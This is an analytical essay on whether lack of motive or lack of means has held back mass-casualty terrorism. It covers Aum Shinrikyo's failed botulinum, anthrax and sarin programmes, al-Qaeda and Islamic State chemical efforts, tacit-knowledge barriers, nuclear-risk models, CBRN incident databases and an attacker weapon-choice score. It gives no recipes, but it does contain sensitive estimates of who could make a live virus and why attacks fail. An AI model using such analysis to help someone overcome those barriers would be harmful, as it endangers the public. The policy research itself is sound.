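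In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) asks who would deliberately press a "doomsday button" if everyone had one. Anyone who wanted to cause human extinction would have to be both suicidal and "omnicidal", meaning willing to kill everyone else. That rules out nearly all governments and political terrorists. Torres then looks for types of people who come close to meeting both conditions, and the evidence is better for some types than for others.

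Apocalyptic believers have the strongest record of organized violence. Aum wanted to set off a world war that its own members would survive, and the Islamic State expected to take part in a final battle in Syria. But apocalyptic belief is very common and rarely violent. In a 2010 Pew poll that Torres cites, 41 percent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue that the danger comes from an activist minority who think they must bring about the end themselves. Even they usually expect a chosen few to live on. Other sects have killed themselves, as 39 members of Heaven's Gate did in 1997. Torres knows of no notable group that set out to kill both itself and everyone else.

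Some ecological extremists have said openly that they want mass death. RISE, a small Chicago group in the 1970s, wanted to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with environmentally conscious revolutionaries, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*. Kallenborn and Ackerman also quote the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, who said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation by pressing a button if it meant millions of people would die. Linkola, a fisherman and writer, never attacked anyone. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in 2010, demanded that people stop having children. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilized the human race. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants humanity to die out but rejects violence.

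The misanthropic type is harder to find outside philosophy. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that if reducing suffering is all that matters, the kindest act might be to end all life painlessly. Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote in 2023 that no violent group or individual had yet explicitly adopted this view. Guy Edward Bartkus later came close to doing so. He called himself a pro-mortalist and objected to bringing people into existence without their consent. In May 2025 he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others.

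Torres suspects that idiosyncratic attackers, who act on private grievances, are the most numerous type. The main example is the pair who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. Their largest bombs failed, and Torres notes that working bombs could have killed all 488 people in the cafeteria. The pair plainly wanted to kill more people than they could. Torres also says they would have ended the world if they could, but that is a much bigger claim. They hated their school, and they wanted notoriety, which requires survivors.

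The button test also measures something different from the motive that matters for this question. Pressing a button takes no work, so the test counts people like Linkola, who might wish for mass death but never act to bring it about. But the button would cause extinction, which is far more than a catastrophe that kills thousands, and many people who would refuse to press it might still use a weapon that killed 10,000 of their enemies. Torres excludes al-Qaeda, for example, because it wanted to change humanity and not destroy it, yet al-Qaeda carried out the September 11 attacks.

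Kallenborn and Ackerman accept the argument from large numbers but add a point missing from Bostrom's version, that destruction on that scale is currently much harder for one person than for a group. A group needs a shared reason to act. Private delusions and personal despair are hard to share, and although ideologies can spread, few call for the end of the world. The difficulty of the task therefore stops most people with the most extreme motives, because they can't find anyone to help them.

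This screen would disappear if software could replace the helpers. Kallenborn and Ackerman still judge terrorists extremely unlikely to cause existential harm, at least in the near to medium term, but they also find that the ambition of those who wanted such harm has "vastly outweighed their capability". Few people have the motive, then, but a lack of means has limited those who do.

### Whether the capable are the willing

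Amodei's claim that ability and motive are negatively correlated fits ordinary crime, where people with more schooling commit fewer violent offences, but it fits political violence much less well. The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog collected biographical details of 404 members of violent Islamist groups for work they published in 2009 and later expanded into the book *Engineers of Jihad*. Of the 284 members whose education they could establish, 196 (69 percent) had attended university. Of the 178 whose subject they knew, 78 (44 percent) had studied engineering. Engineers were three to four times as common as expected from their share of graduates.

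This bears on Amodei's reply that educated terrorists look common only because unskilled ones fail. The list included people whose plots had failed and people who had never attacked anything, so inclusion did not depend on success. It did favour people prominent enough to leave a biography, who are more likely to be leaders and perhaps graduates, but that would not explain why engineers outnumbered other graduates. Gambetta and Hertog doubted that the groups had recruited engineers for their technical skills. They suggested instead that engineers tend to like order and certainty, and that ambitious graduates were frustrated in countries with few good jobs. Engineers were not overrepresented in Saudi Arabia, where they had better prospects.

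The Saudi exception supports part of Amodei's argument. Engineers there had promising careers to lose, and they were no more drawn to violence than other graduates. Good career prospects may be the real protection, and skill is only a rough sign of them. If so, a skilled worker whose career collapses is a greater risk than the profession's average suggests.

This evidence counts against a general rule that education filters out violent people. It doesn't show that biologists are likely to attack, because engineers are not virologists and joining a jihadist group is not the same as wanting to kill thousands of civilians. GovAI assumes in its model that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are more likely than less trained people to try to make a virus for an attack.

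The most important case is Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, who had worked on anthrax for about two decades. The FBI concluded that he alone posted the anthrax letters that killed five people and made 17 others ill in 2001. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him. A National Research Council panel reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

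If the FBI was right, a man with expert training, a secure job and legitimate access to a deadly pathogen became a murderer. He had everything that Amodei expects to hold people back. But he doesn't seem to have wanted mass death. Investigators thought he feared for the anthrax vaccine programme he worked on and wanted to show that the country needed it. Some of the letters named anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin, which makes little sense if the sender wanted to kill as many people as possible. The case is a reason not to rely on the good character of experts, but it also suggests that someone able to kill more people may stop at a few.

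Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, is a less clear example. He had taught mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, and his bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. He wanted to bring down industrial civilization, and Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button to do so. Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski was not a biologist. But Kaczynski was highly intelligent and had 17 years to learn another subject, and he kept mailing bombs to individuals. His cabin had no electricity, which would have made it difficult to set up a laboratory, but he may also never have wanted one.

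Two men are too few to show whether a correlation exists. Even a correct count of expert attackers would leave the rate very uncertain. If one attack occurs in a given period, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 attacks per period. There is also no comparison group, because untrained people have never been able to release a pathogen, and nobody knows how many would if they could. The evidence does suggest that the answer depends on the kind of violence. People who kill over private grievances are often unskilled and isolated, as Amodei expects, while people who kill for a cause are often educated.

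### Motives that leave no trace

On March 3, 2006, a recent graduate named Mohammed Taheri-Azar drove a rented car into a crowd of students at the University of North Carolina, where Kurzman teaches. He injured nine people and killed nobody. He had earlier thought of joining the military to drop a nuclear bomb on Washington, but his eyesight was too poor for a pilot. He then wanted a particular pistol, but gave up when he learned the permit required three friends to vouch for his good character.

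It is hard to say what limited him. He wished for a catastrophe and had no means of causing one, but he also gave up on getting a pistol because of the permit application. He belongs among the people who want mass death if we count wishes, but not if we count effort. If he had lost heart after the application, nobody would have known about either plan. Abandoned plots of this kind rarely leave a record, so the number of known plotters is only a minimum for the number of people who had the motive. People who see no way to succeed may never start plotting, and some of them might form the intention only once a method looked easy.

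Analysts can also overestimate intent. Jenkins describes how governments changed the way they judged threats after September 11. Analysts had previously started from an enemy's intentions and capabilities, but now they often started from a weakness, such as an unguarded reservoir, and imagined a terrorist who would exploit it. Real terrorists heard the resulting public speculation and talked about it among themselves, and intelligence services could then take this chatter as confirmation. Some evidence of intent may therefore come from the analysts' own fears. Kurzman concedes that hidden terrorists can't be counted, and that no evidence can completely refute the belief that there are many of them.

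The number of people with such motives also rises and falls, so a good estimate soon goes out of date. Kurzman reported in 2011 that tens of thousands of recruits had passed through camps in Afghanistan in the five years before September 11, and that officials later estimated that fewer than 2,000 militants had trained in the main camps in Pakistan. Within a few years the Islamic State had drawn tens of thousands of foreign fighters to Syria and Iraq, and Kurzman published a second edition of his book *The Missing Martyrs* (2011) in 2019 to account for this. Even 40,000 fighters would be only one in 45,000 of the world's 1.8 billion Muslims, but that is more than double his earlier maximum. Forecasts of such changes have a mixed record. Torres predicted in 2016 that environmental damage would produce more ecological and apocalyptic terrorism. Ten years later global terrorism was at its lowest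 level in a decade, although that total could hide growth in a small and dangerous part of it.

All this makes a low number of attacks very hard to interpret. To use invented numbers, attacks could be rare both in a world where 10,000 people want mass death and almost none of them can cause it, and in a world where only one person at a time wants it and that person is fairly capable.

| | Many willing, hardly any able | One willing, fairly able |
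|---|---|---|
| People who want mass death | 10,000 | 1 |
| Yearly chance that each succeeds | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of no attack in 25 years | 78% | 78% |
| Attacks per year if a tool gives each a 1 in 10 chance | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Twenty-five years without an attack would be equally likely in both worlds, so they would not favor either explanation. If a tool made everyone ten times as likely to succeed, expected attacks would rise to 0.1 a year in both worlds, and we still couldn't tell them apart. The expected number of attacks would differ greatly only once the tool made success fairly likely for anyone who tried, and by then it would be too late to learn from the result.

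Failures are more informative. If each of the 10,000 willing people in the first world had even a 1 percent chance per year of being arrested or bungling an attempt in public, the authorities would discover about 100 of them a year. In the second world, they would discover one a century. The real record is much closer to the second. Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, and most of those did not aim to kill thousands. This supports the motive explanation, unless most of the 10,000 never started because they saw no way to succeed.

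## What stopped the groups that tried

Very few groups have both wanted to cause mass death and spent years working towards it. Their failures are the most direct evidence on whether a lack of means prevents catastrophic misuse, because a lack of motive can't explain them. The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes with the help of former insiders, some of them on death row.

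### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, founded Aum as a yoga school in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its worldwide membership at about 50,000, most of them in Russia, and its assets at more than $1 billion. Asahara's inner circle included a physicist who had worked at Kobe Steel, a telecommunications engineer from Japan's space agency, a doctor, a chemist with a master's degree and a virologist from Kyoto University.

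Aum killed its first victim in 1989, a member who wanted to leave after seeing the leaders cover up an accidental death. Later that year its members murdered a lawyer who represented the families of followers, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 Aum spent about $7 million on a parliamentary election in which Asahara won 1,783 of some 500,000 votes. He concluded that the public was not worth saving and that Aum should hasten the apocalypse he had been predicting. Danzig and colleagues found no sign that anyone in the inner circle objected to moving from murdering chosen enemies to killing people at random, or to using biological weapons instead of rope.

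Asahara had asked his followers for the most potent poison there was, and one of them suggested botulinum toxin. In 1990 the cult brewed an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid that was supposed to contain the toxin, and sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody was poisoned, not even a member who slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned. In 1993 Aum tried anthrax, using a vaccine strain, and sprayed at least ten tons of slurry in and around Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police collected samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack. Bleek reports that Asahara came to suspect that Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

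The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, made the nerve agent sarin in a laboratory, and Asahara ordered a factory that would produce two tons a day. About a hundred members worked on it in such a hurry that corrosive chemicals leaked from badly welded pipes. After a serious accident in July 1994 and months of further trouble, the cult shut the factory down before it had mass-produced any sarin.

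The laboratory supply was enough to kill people. In June 1994, Aum released sarin near the homes of judges in Matsumoto, killing seven people (Zanders, 1999, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). On March 20, 1995, members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. The cult had thrown away its purer sarin a few months earlier because it feared a police search, and it rushed the subway attack because it again expected one. Danzig and colleagues think that purer sarin or a better way of spreading it would have killed many more people.

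### What went wrong inside the cult

Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had trained as a virologist, but botulinum and anthrax come from bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the report's launch, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He added that a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Chemists can also quickly check whether they have made what they wanted, but Endo's colleagues never knew whether he had failed to get a dangerous strain or had got one and spoiled it. When an attack failed, Endo blamed the sprayers, while others thought the bacteria were at fault.

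Because Aum worked in secret, it couldn't advertise for a bacteriologist the way a company would have. It kept the work within a circle of about a dozen people who had already committed crimes together, and it built its own pumps and sprayers when it could have bought better ones. Secrecy also cut the programme off from anyone who could have said plainly that it was failing.

Aum's hierarchy made matters worse. Endo owed his high position mostly to religious devotion and fundraising, and he kept his programme through years of failure. Tsuchiya was the better scientist but ranked lower. When he protested that his superiors had chosen an inferior way to make sarin, they reprimanded him and went ahead. Zanders argues that a tightly integrated, ideologically uniform group has the best chance of producing advanced weapons. Aum's history only partly supports him, because Asahara could assign money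 and people to a weapon overnight, but nobody could tell him that his deadlines were unrealistic.

The Japanese police barely investigated Aum, even after finding one of its badges in the murdered lawyer's home. But when they arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, Aum expected a raid and dismantled the weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure may not deter such a group but can disrupt it badly. Their rule of thumb is that a bomb-maker needs days, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years, so the most destructive projects also risk discovery for the longest time.

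Aum is therefore a clear case of a group that had the motive but was held back by its means. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that it failed despite impressive resources, dedicated people and high motivation. The lesson for the next group is less clear, because Bleek thinks Aum's own bungling mattered as much as the difficulty of the task. A well-run group would probably have failed too if the task was too hard, but it might have succeeded if Aum failed because it put a virologist in charge of bacteria.

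Aum may have failed partly because the beliefs that gave it its motive also damaged its competence. People who take their leader for a messiah are more likely to follow him into mass murder, but they are also more likely to let him choose scientists for their piety. It is uncertain how far this generalizes, since the September 11 hijackers were both fanatical and disciplined, though their plan didn't require a laboratory.

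Aum also went back to its weapons after every failure, accident and scare, and its sarin eventually worked. Tomomasa Nakagawa, the cult's doctor, told his interviewers that Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years. He may be right, but he was not a chemist, and Tsuchiya said he understood nothing about chemistry.

### Groups with more limited aims, and groups with an army

In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Their commune wanted to win a county election, and its leaders were testing a way to keep other voters at home. The attack was simple, and they had a medical laboratory and a nurse to run it, so lack of skill didn't stop them. The police didn't stop them either. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and investigators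 found the laboratory only after Rajneesh fell out with his deputies in 1985 and publicly accused them.

The leaders ended the poisonings themselves when their wider plan for the election collapsed. They had picked a germ that rarely kills, which suited their purpose. Motive limited the harm here, although nobody can tell whether the same people could have made something much deadlier.

Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted to kill on a large scale. Before September 11, Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who had lost his post because of his militant views. Mahmood sketched a bomb for him, and bin Laden boasted of having the material for one, which was almost certainly untrue. Al-Qaeda also recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and a Malaysian with an American science degree to work on anthrax in Afghanistan. The group doesn't seem to have obtained a dangerous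 strain before it lost its laboratory and sanctuary in the US-led invasion of late 2001. A lack of material had delayed the project before the invasion ended it, so it is impossible to say whether al-Qaeda would have succeeded with a few more years.

Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq tried a simpler weapon, setting off a series of bombs loaded with chlorine from late 2006 to mid-2007. Chlorine was easy to get because it is used in the region to purify water, but the bombers didn't know how to make it deadly. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against them, said people were dying in the blasts but none had died of the chlorine. American forces killed or captured many of the bomb-makers.

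The Islamic State, which grew out of that branch, had advantages no other terrorist group has matched. It had some 30,000 fighters and for a time taxed a population larger than New York City's. One of its weapons specialists was an Iraqi who had worked for Saddam Hussein's government. The group used chlorine dozens of times and made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but the mustard gas was much weaker than what armies used in the First World War. An air strike killed the specialist in January 2015, and the group later lost the territory where it had its workshops.

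The Islamic State's case is better evidence than Aum's that the task is difficult, because the Islamic State had more people and territory and was less eccentrically managed. But it was fighting a war on several fronts under constant bombing. It put most of its effort into guns, car bombs and artillery, so its poor results with gas may partly reflect its low interest in the weapon.

Smaller plots have produced even less. Police stopped Islamist militants trying to make the poison ricin in Britain in 2003 and Germany in 2018, and in 2025 Indian police arrested a doctor carrying material for it. None of them had used ricin on anyone. Even without the arrests, they might have failed for lack of skill, since ricin is very hard to use for killing large numbers of people.

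### Skill that instructions don't convey

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, gives the fullest explanation for these failures in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Her evidence includes large Cold War state programmes as well as Aum. She argues that the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and written instructions don't fully convey. For example, a microbiologist may notice that a culture looks wrong without being able to say exactly why. Much of this skill belongs to teams and particular laboratories, so groups lose it when people leave, work in isolation or distrust one another.

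Even governments have struggled with this. When the Soviet Union set up anthrax production at a new plant in Kazakhstan, its specialists had written protocols and experienced colleagues to consult, but still needed years to make the process work. She therefore argues that organization matters as much as expertise. A clandestine group has to keep its members apart to stay hidden, which prevents them from learning from one another. Aum closely fits this pattern, since its specialists couldn't consult outsiders and their superiors ignored them.

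Her critics reply that the skills are no longer so scarce. Biologists have simplified many procedures, and companies sell kits, made-to-order DNA and laboratory work that researchers once had to do themselves. *Science* reported in 2017 that Canadian scientists had used mail-order DNA to rebuild horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. *Non-State actors' pursuit of CBRN weapons* (2016), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, argued that more groups might acquire the relevant knowledge and skills, but that technical barriers to a working weapon remained.

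The horsepox work is good evidence that money and commercial services can replace some steps, but weaker evidence about what beginners could do, because the scientists were experienced virologists in a well-equipped university laboratory. Commercial services also don't address the organizational half of Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. A group that pays a company to do a step still has to notice when the product is faulty, and a secretive group will be bad at that for the same organizational reasons.

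In a GovAI report, Luca Righetti estimated that as of 2025, without further help from AI, about 20 percent of people with doctorates in laboratory biology could synthesize a virus in a laboratory, compared with 1 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. If so, most trained biologists would fail, as Ouagrham-Gormley's argument implies. But Righetti counts about 150,000 people with such doctorates, so about 30,000 could succeed. The skill barrier stops nearly everyone who works alone without training, but it offers much less protection against a group that recruits someone with the skill. Aum looked for such a person among its own believers and didn't find one.

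### Nuclear weapons

The main obstacle to nuclear terrorism is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium. No amount of instruction would remove this obstacle, since only governments have produced enough of either for a bomb. Aum bought land in Australia in the hope of mining uranium, and one of its leaders travelled repeatedly to Russia to try to buy weapons. In *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor*, Daly, Parachini and Rosenau conclude that neither money nor the shelter of a friendly state guarantees success. Swindlers fooled even sophisticated terrorists seeking nuclear material, and Russian stocks were better guarded than many Western analysts had claimed.

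Experts disagree sharply about how well the difficulty of getting and using a nuclear bomb protects the world. In 2006 Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, modeled how many groups seek a bomb, how often they try to get material and how likely each route is to work. With inputs he considered plausible, the model gave a 29 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack per decade. The political scientist John Mueller (2009) listed about twenty steps that a group would have to complete, from finding a corrupt insider to setting off the bomb in the right place. A group with an even chance at each step would succeed about once in a million attempts, and one with a one-in-three chance at each would succeed about once in 3.5 billion. GovAI cites Bunn and Mueller as an example of experts reaching vastly different conclusions with similar models.

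Part of the gap arises because Mueller's figure is for one attempt and Bunn's is for all attempts over ten years. But at one in a million, it would take more than 300,000 attempts to reach 29 percent, and far fewer have been made. The main dispute is over the chance of success at each step, which greatly affects the overall odds. A group with a 90 percent chance at each of the twenty steps would succeed 12 percent of the time. If its chance was only 50 percent but it could retry each failed step once, its odds would improve from one in a million to about one in 300.

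Aum's record suggests that determined groups try again. Mueller also treats the steps as independent, but a group skilful enough to steal uranium would probably be good at smuggling it too. Both points make his figure too low. However, a failed theft usually alerts the police, so a group may not get a second chance at the steps that matter most.

There has been no nuclear attack in the twenty years since Bunn's estimate. The chance of that was about 50 percent if Bunn was right and practically 100 percent if Mueller was, which favours Mueller by two to one. This is weak evidence, and Bunn's figure may also have been about right in 2006, with governments then reducing the risk by securing their stocks, as Bunn was urging. Whoever is closer, nuclear terrorism is limited by means rather than motive, because the material, unlike a skill, is kept at a few hundred sites that governments can guard.

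### Counting the attempts

Famous cases may not be typical, so researchers have tried to record every case. Binder and Ackerman (2021), in *Pick Your POICN*, introduced a database of 517 events between 1990 and 2017 in which non-state actors pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The actors used a weapon in 224 of these events, or 43 percent, according to *Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents seek such weapons. The *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite*, from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, describes a successor database with 593 events up to 2024.

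The four-in-ten success rate counts any use, however little harm it did. It includes a man putting pesticide in someone's food as well as the chlorine bombs in Iraq. None of the 224 uses killed thousands of people. Only 107 events in one release of the database were biological, and those include plots that never reached an attack.

The rate is also too high even as a measure of use, because abandoned plots rarely leave a record. War on the Rocks published a breakdown of 88 American events from 1990 to 2013. The perpetrators used the weapon in 47 of them, plotted or tried to acquire one without success in 35, and possessed one without using it in only six. Taken literally, 89 percent of those who got hold of a weapon went on to use it, but it is more likely that the count misses most people who acquired a poison and then lost interest.

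Attacks that stay secret are also missing from the record. Investigators could easily have gone on believing that the Oregon outbreak was an accident. Aum's biological attacks went unnoticed for years, and if the cult had disbanded in 1994, those attacks might never have entered any database. Even known attacks are hard to count. Nakagawa pointed out in a letter to Danzig that Aum's spraying in 1990 could be counted as 20 to 40 attacks, as a single series of attacks, or, because the liquid contained no working toxin, as no attack at all.

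Some errors run in the opposite direction. START faulted earlier collections for treating all sources as equally reliable and for including events that nobody had properly verified. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* used the database to study how the authorities stopped plots. It found that searches and surveillance were often responsible, but in many cases the reason was unknown. The database therefore can't show how many of these plotters would have succeeded if nobody had intervened.

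### Those who never began

After Aum's attack, many experts expected imitators. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in the next five years at 50 percent, according to GovAI. The chlorine bombs in Iraq arguably fulfilled that forecast within two years, but the predicted mass-casualty attack has still not happened. More than thirty years after Tokyo, terrorists have killed few people with chemical weapons and fewer with biological ones. In 2016 one gunman killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, more than twice as many as Aum killed with sarin in Matsumoto and Tokyo combined.

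Aum's lack of imitators fits both explanations. Other groups may have seen that Aum killed 13 people in Tokyo despite its money and scientists, and decided that they could never do better. Or hardly any other groups may have wanted what Aum wanted.

The evidence is much better for determined groups. Aum sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin around an international airport and a national parliament, and its members were prepared for the consequences. If someone had given Endo the skills he lacked and a sprayer that worked, thousands of people might have died in 1990. One such group in several decades is enough to make access important, even if nearly everyone else would leave the same tools alone. But Aum's failure doesn't show how many others would do so, because everyone in these case studies had already decided to try.

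## Why attackers leave available weapons unused

Most attackers who set out to kill use a gun, a knife, a bomb or a car. They may not use deadlier weapons because they can't get them, or because a familiar weapon suits their purpose better. In the second case, making deadlier weapons easier to get may change nothing.

### Weapon choice as a decision

A simple score captures the main considerations:

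Score = chance of success × (gain − harm to the attacker's own side) − effort and delay

Gain means progress toward whatever the attacker wants, such as revenge, publicity or a change of government, so it needn't rise with the number of deaths. The attacker's own side includes comrades, family and supporters. Effort and delay include money, months of work and the risk of arrest. Few attackers would make this calculation explicitly, but anyone who chooses the handier weapon is making a rough version of it.

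Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful shooting or bombing is worth 50 points to an attacker and harms nobody on his side. A new weapon would be worth 200 points but would do 100 points of harm to his own people.

| Weapon | Chance of success | Effort and delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun or bomb | 80% | 5 | 35 |
| New weapon, no special tools | 5% | 60 | −55 |
| New weapon, good tools | 30% | 30 | 0 |
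| New weapon, excellent tools | 60% | 20 | 40 |

Good tools make success six times as likely and halve the effort, but the attacker still strongly prefers the gun. Excellent tools only double the chance of success again, yet he then switches to the new weapon. Someone counting attacks would have seen no effect from the good tools and might have concluded that access didn't matter. Real attackers differ, so they wouldn't all switch at once, but use of the new weapon could stay near zero for years and then rise quickly. This is why Amodei is not very reassured by the fact that nobody has used a capability yet.

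Easier access matters most for attackers who don't care who else dies. An attacker with nobody to protect would score the new weapon at 30 with good tools, almost level with the gun, and at 100 with excellent ones. Some attackers would never switch from the gun. If the new weapon did 170 points of harm to an attacker's own side, that attacker would score it at only 30 even if it worked every time and took no effort.

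A general-purpose tool may also improve the old weapons. If it raised the gun's chance of success to 90 percent and cut the effort to 2, the gun would score 43, still above the new weapon's 40.

### Why biological weapons compare badly

Biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience told Abi Olvera, in interviews for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (2026), that biological weapons are hard to make and also poor weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or keep it from infecting people they never meant to harm. Protecting their own population would take a vaccination programme, which is hard to hide. Olvera argues that a bomb, gun, chemical weapon or cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable for almost any practical goal. AI can help plan all of these kinds of attack, so she doesn't think it has yet changed the comparison much.

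Transformer recounts that in 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst urged a subordinate to infect Native Americans with smallpox through contaminated blankets. Many adults from Britain had survived smallpox as children and were immune, so Amherst had much less to fear for his own side than a modern attacker would.

Olvera's argument is strongest for armies and political groups. It is weaker for anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person and can be sent to chosen targets, as it was in the 2001 letters. It is weakest for anyone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't care who dies. Aum Shinrikyo kept returning to biological weapons despite these drawbacks. Olvera also names developments that could change the comparison, including pathogens that target people by ancestry or sex, automated laboratories, and economic upheaval that leaves more people with a grievance.

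Two experts gave Olvera widely different estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 life-science faculty and doctoral students. He judged that 20,000 to 30,000 had the technical ability and equipment, and that about a third of those could work out the method on their own, which leaves 6,000 to 10,000. Adding the private sector could multiply the total by 1.5 to 3, bringing it to up to 30,000.

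Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute estimated that 40 to 70 people could turn an assembled genome into a live virus without supervision. He started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including industry scientists and technicians. He then assumed that one in ten knew how to do it, that one in ten laboratories had the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for the hundreds of days required.

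According to Olvera, the two men disagreed mainly about how hard it is to produce the live virus and whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night. The second disagreement makes the larger difference, since without the requirement for unsupervised access, Montague's figure would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's estimate for universities. Montague's method probably also underestimates the number, because it treats know-how and equipment as unrelated, when people who know how to produce a live virus tend to work in laboratories equipped for it. If all of them did, his original figure would rise to between 400 and 700.

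The size of this group affects how much we can learn from its restraint. If 30,000 people had been able to make such a weapon throughout the past 25 years and none had used one, we could be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of an attack was below one in 250,000 per person. If only 55 people had been able to, we could be equally confident only that it was below about one in 460. Both limits are far above one in 10 billion, the yearly chance per person that would make it safe for 10 million people to have the means. The restraint of experts is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the ability spread widely, even on Sharkey's higher estimate.

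### What terrorist groups choose

Modern terrorists rely almost entirely on guns and bombs. Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2017), in *Choose Your Weapon*, used data on more than 350 organizations to study how groups choose between the two. A gunman runs a higher risk than a bomber, so a group with few recruits has reason to avoid guns. But guns are more precise, and a group that wants to keep order in a territory needs them. As Koehler-Derrick and Milton expected, both a group's goals and its size affected its choice.

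The theory didn't fit militias or groups whose goals cross national borders. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State both have such goals, so the groups most likely to want a catastrophe may be among those whose choices are hardest to predict.

Suicide bombing is a clearer case of a deadly method that most groups did not adopt. Michael Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) cites a count in which suicide attacks made up 3 percent of terrorist attacks between 1980 and 2001 but caused almost 48 percent of the deaths. That is about 30 times as many deaths per attack as other methods. A bomb could cost as little as $150. Yet the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted the method, and the Palestinian group Fatah took it up only during the uprising that began in 2000.

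Horowitz argues that the main difficulty in adopting suicide attacks is organizational. A group has to find people willing to kill themselves, train them differently and then replace them, and veterans whose status depends on older skills may resist the change. Contact with experienced groups helps. Before al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa in 1998, Osama bin Laden sent some of his people to learn from Hezbollah, although the two groups disagreed about theology.

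In Horowitz's data, religious groups that formed in the five years before the data end in 2006 had a 50 to 60 percent chance of having used suicide bombing. For religious groups that were 22 years old by then, the chance was 15 percent. For young groups without a religious motive, it was never above 7.5 percent. Horowitz takes the age difference as a sign that older organizations find it harder to change. But the younger groups also formed when suicide bombing was already popular, which could explain the same pattern.

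Other researchers dispute Horowitz's whole theory. Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, corrected what they saw as flaws in his research design and found that the case of suicide bombing no longer supported the theory. They put more weight on the incentive to find a tactic that works against a technologically superior enemy. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* instead relates adoption to how collectivist a group's culture is. It remains unclear whether most groups were unable or unwilling to organize suicide attacks, but a shortage of explosives did not hold them back.

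### Vehicle attacks

Cars provide a better test, because almost any adult in a rich country has long been able to drive one into a crowd. Jenkins and Butterworth (2019), in *Smashing Into Crowds*, found 184 deliberate attacks of this kind on the public since 1964, only 59 of them before 2014. The table gives the yearly counts from 2014 on, with the three largest categories of attacker.

| Year | Attacks | Deaths | By jihadists | By Palestinians | By mentally disturbed people |
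|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11 | 62 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 2015 | 19 | 13 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2016 | 11 | 102 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2017 | 36 | 63 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 2018 | 35 | 61 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| 2019 (to September) | 13 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

From 2009 to 2013 there were about three attacks a year, so the 2017 figure is a twelvefold increase, with no comparable change in access to cars. Better reporting explains part of the long-term rise, since old attacks with few casualties are hard to find, but it can't explain a jump from 11 to 36 in one year. The rate has stayed well above its old level. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) counted 270 attacks between 2013 and July 2025, or about 21 a year.

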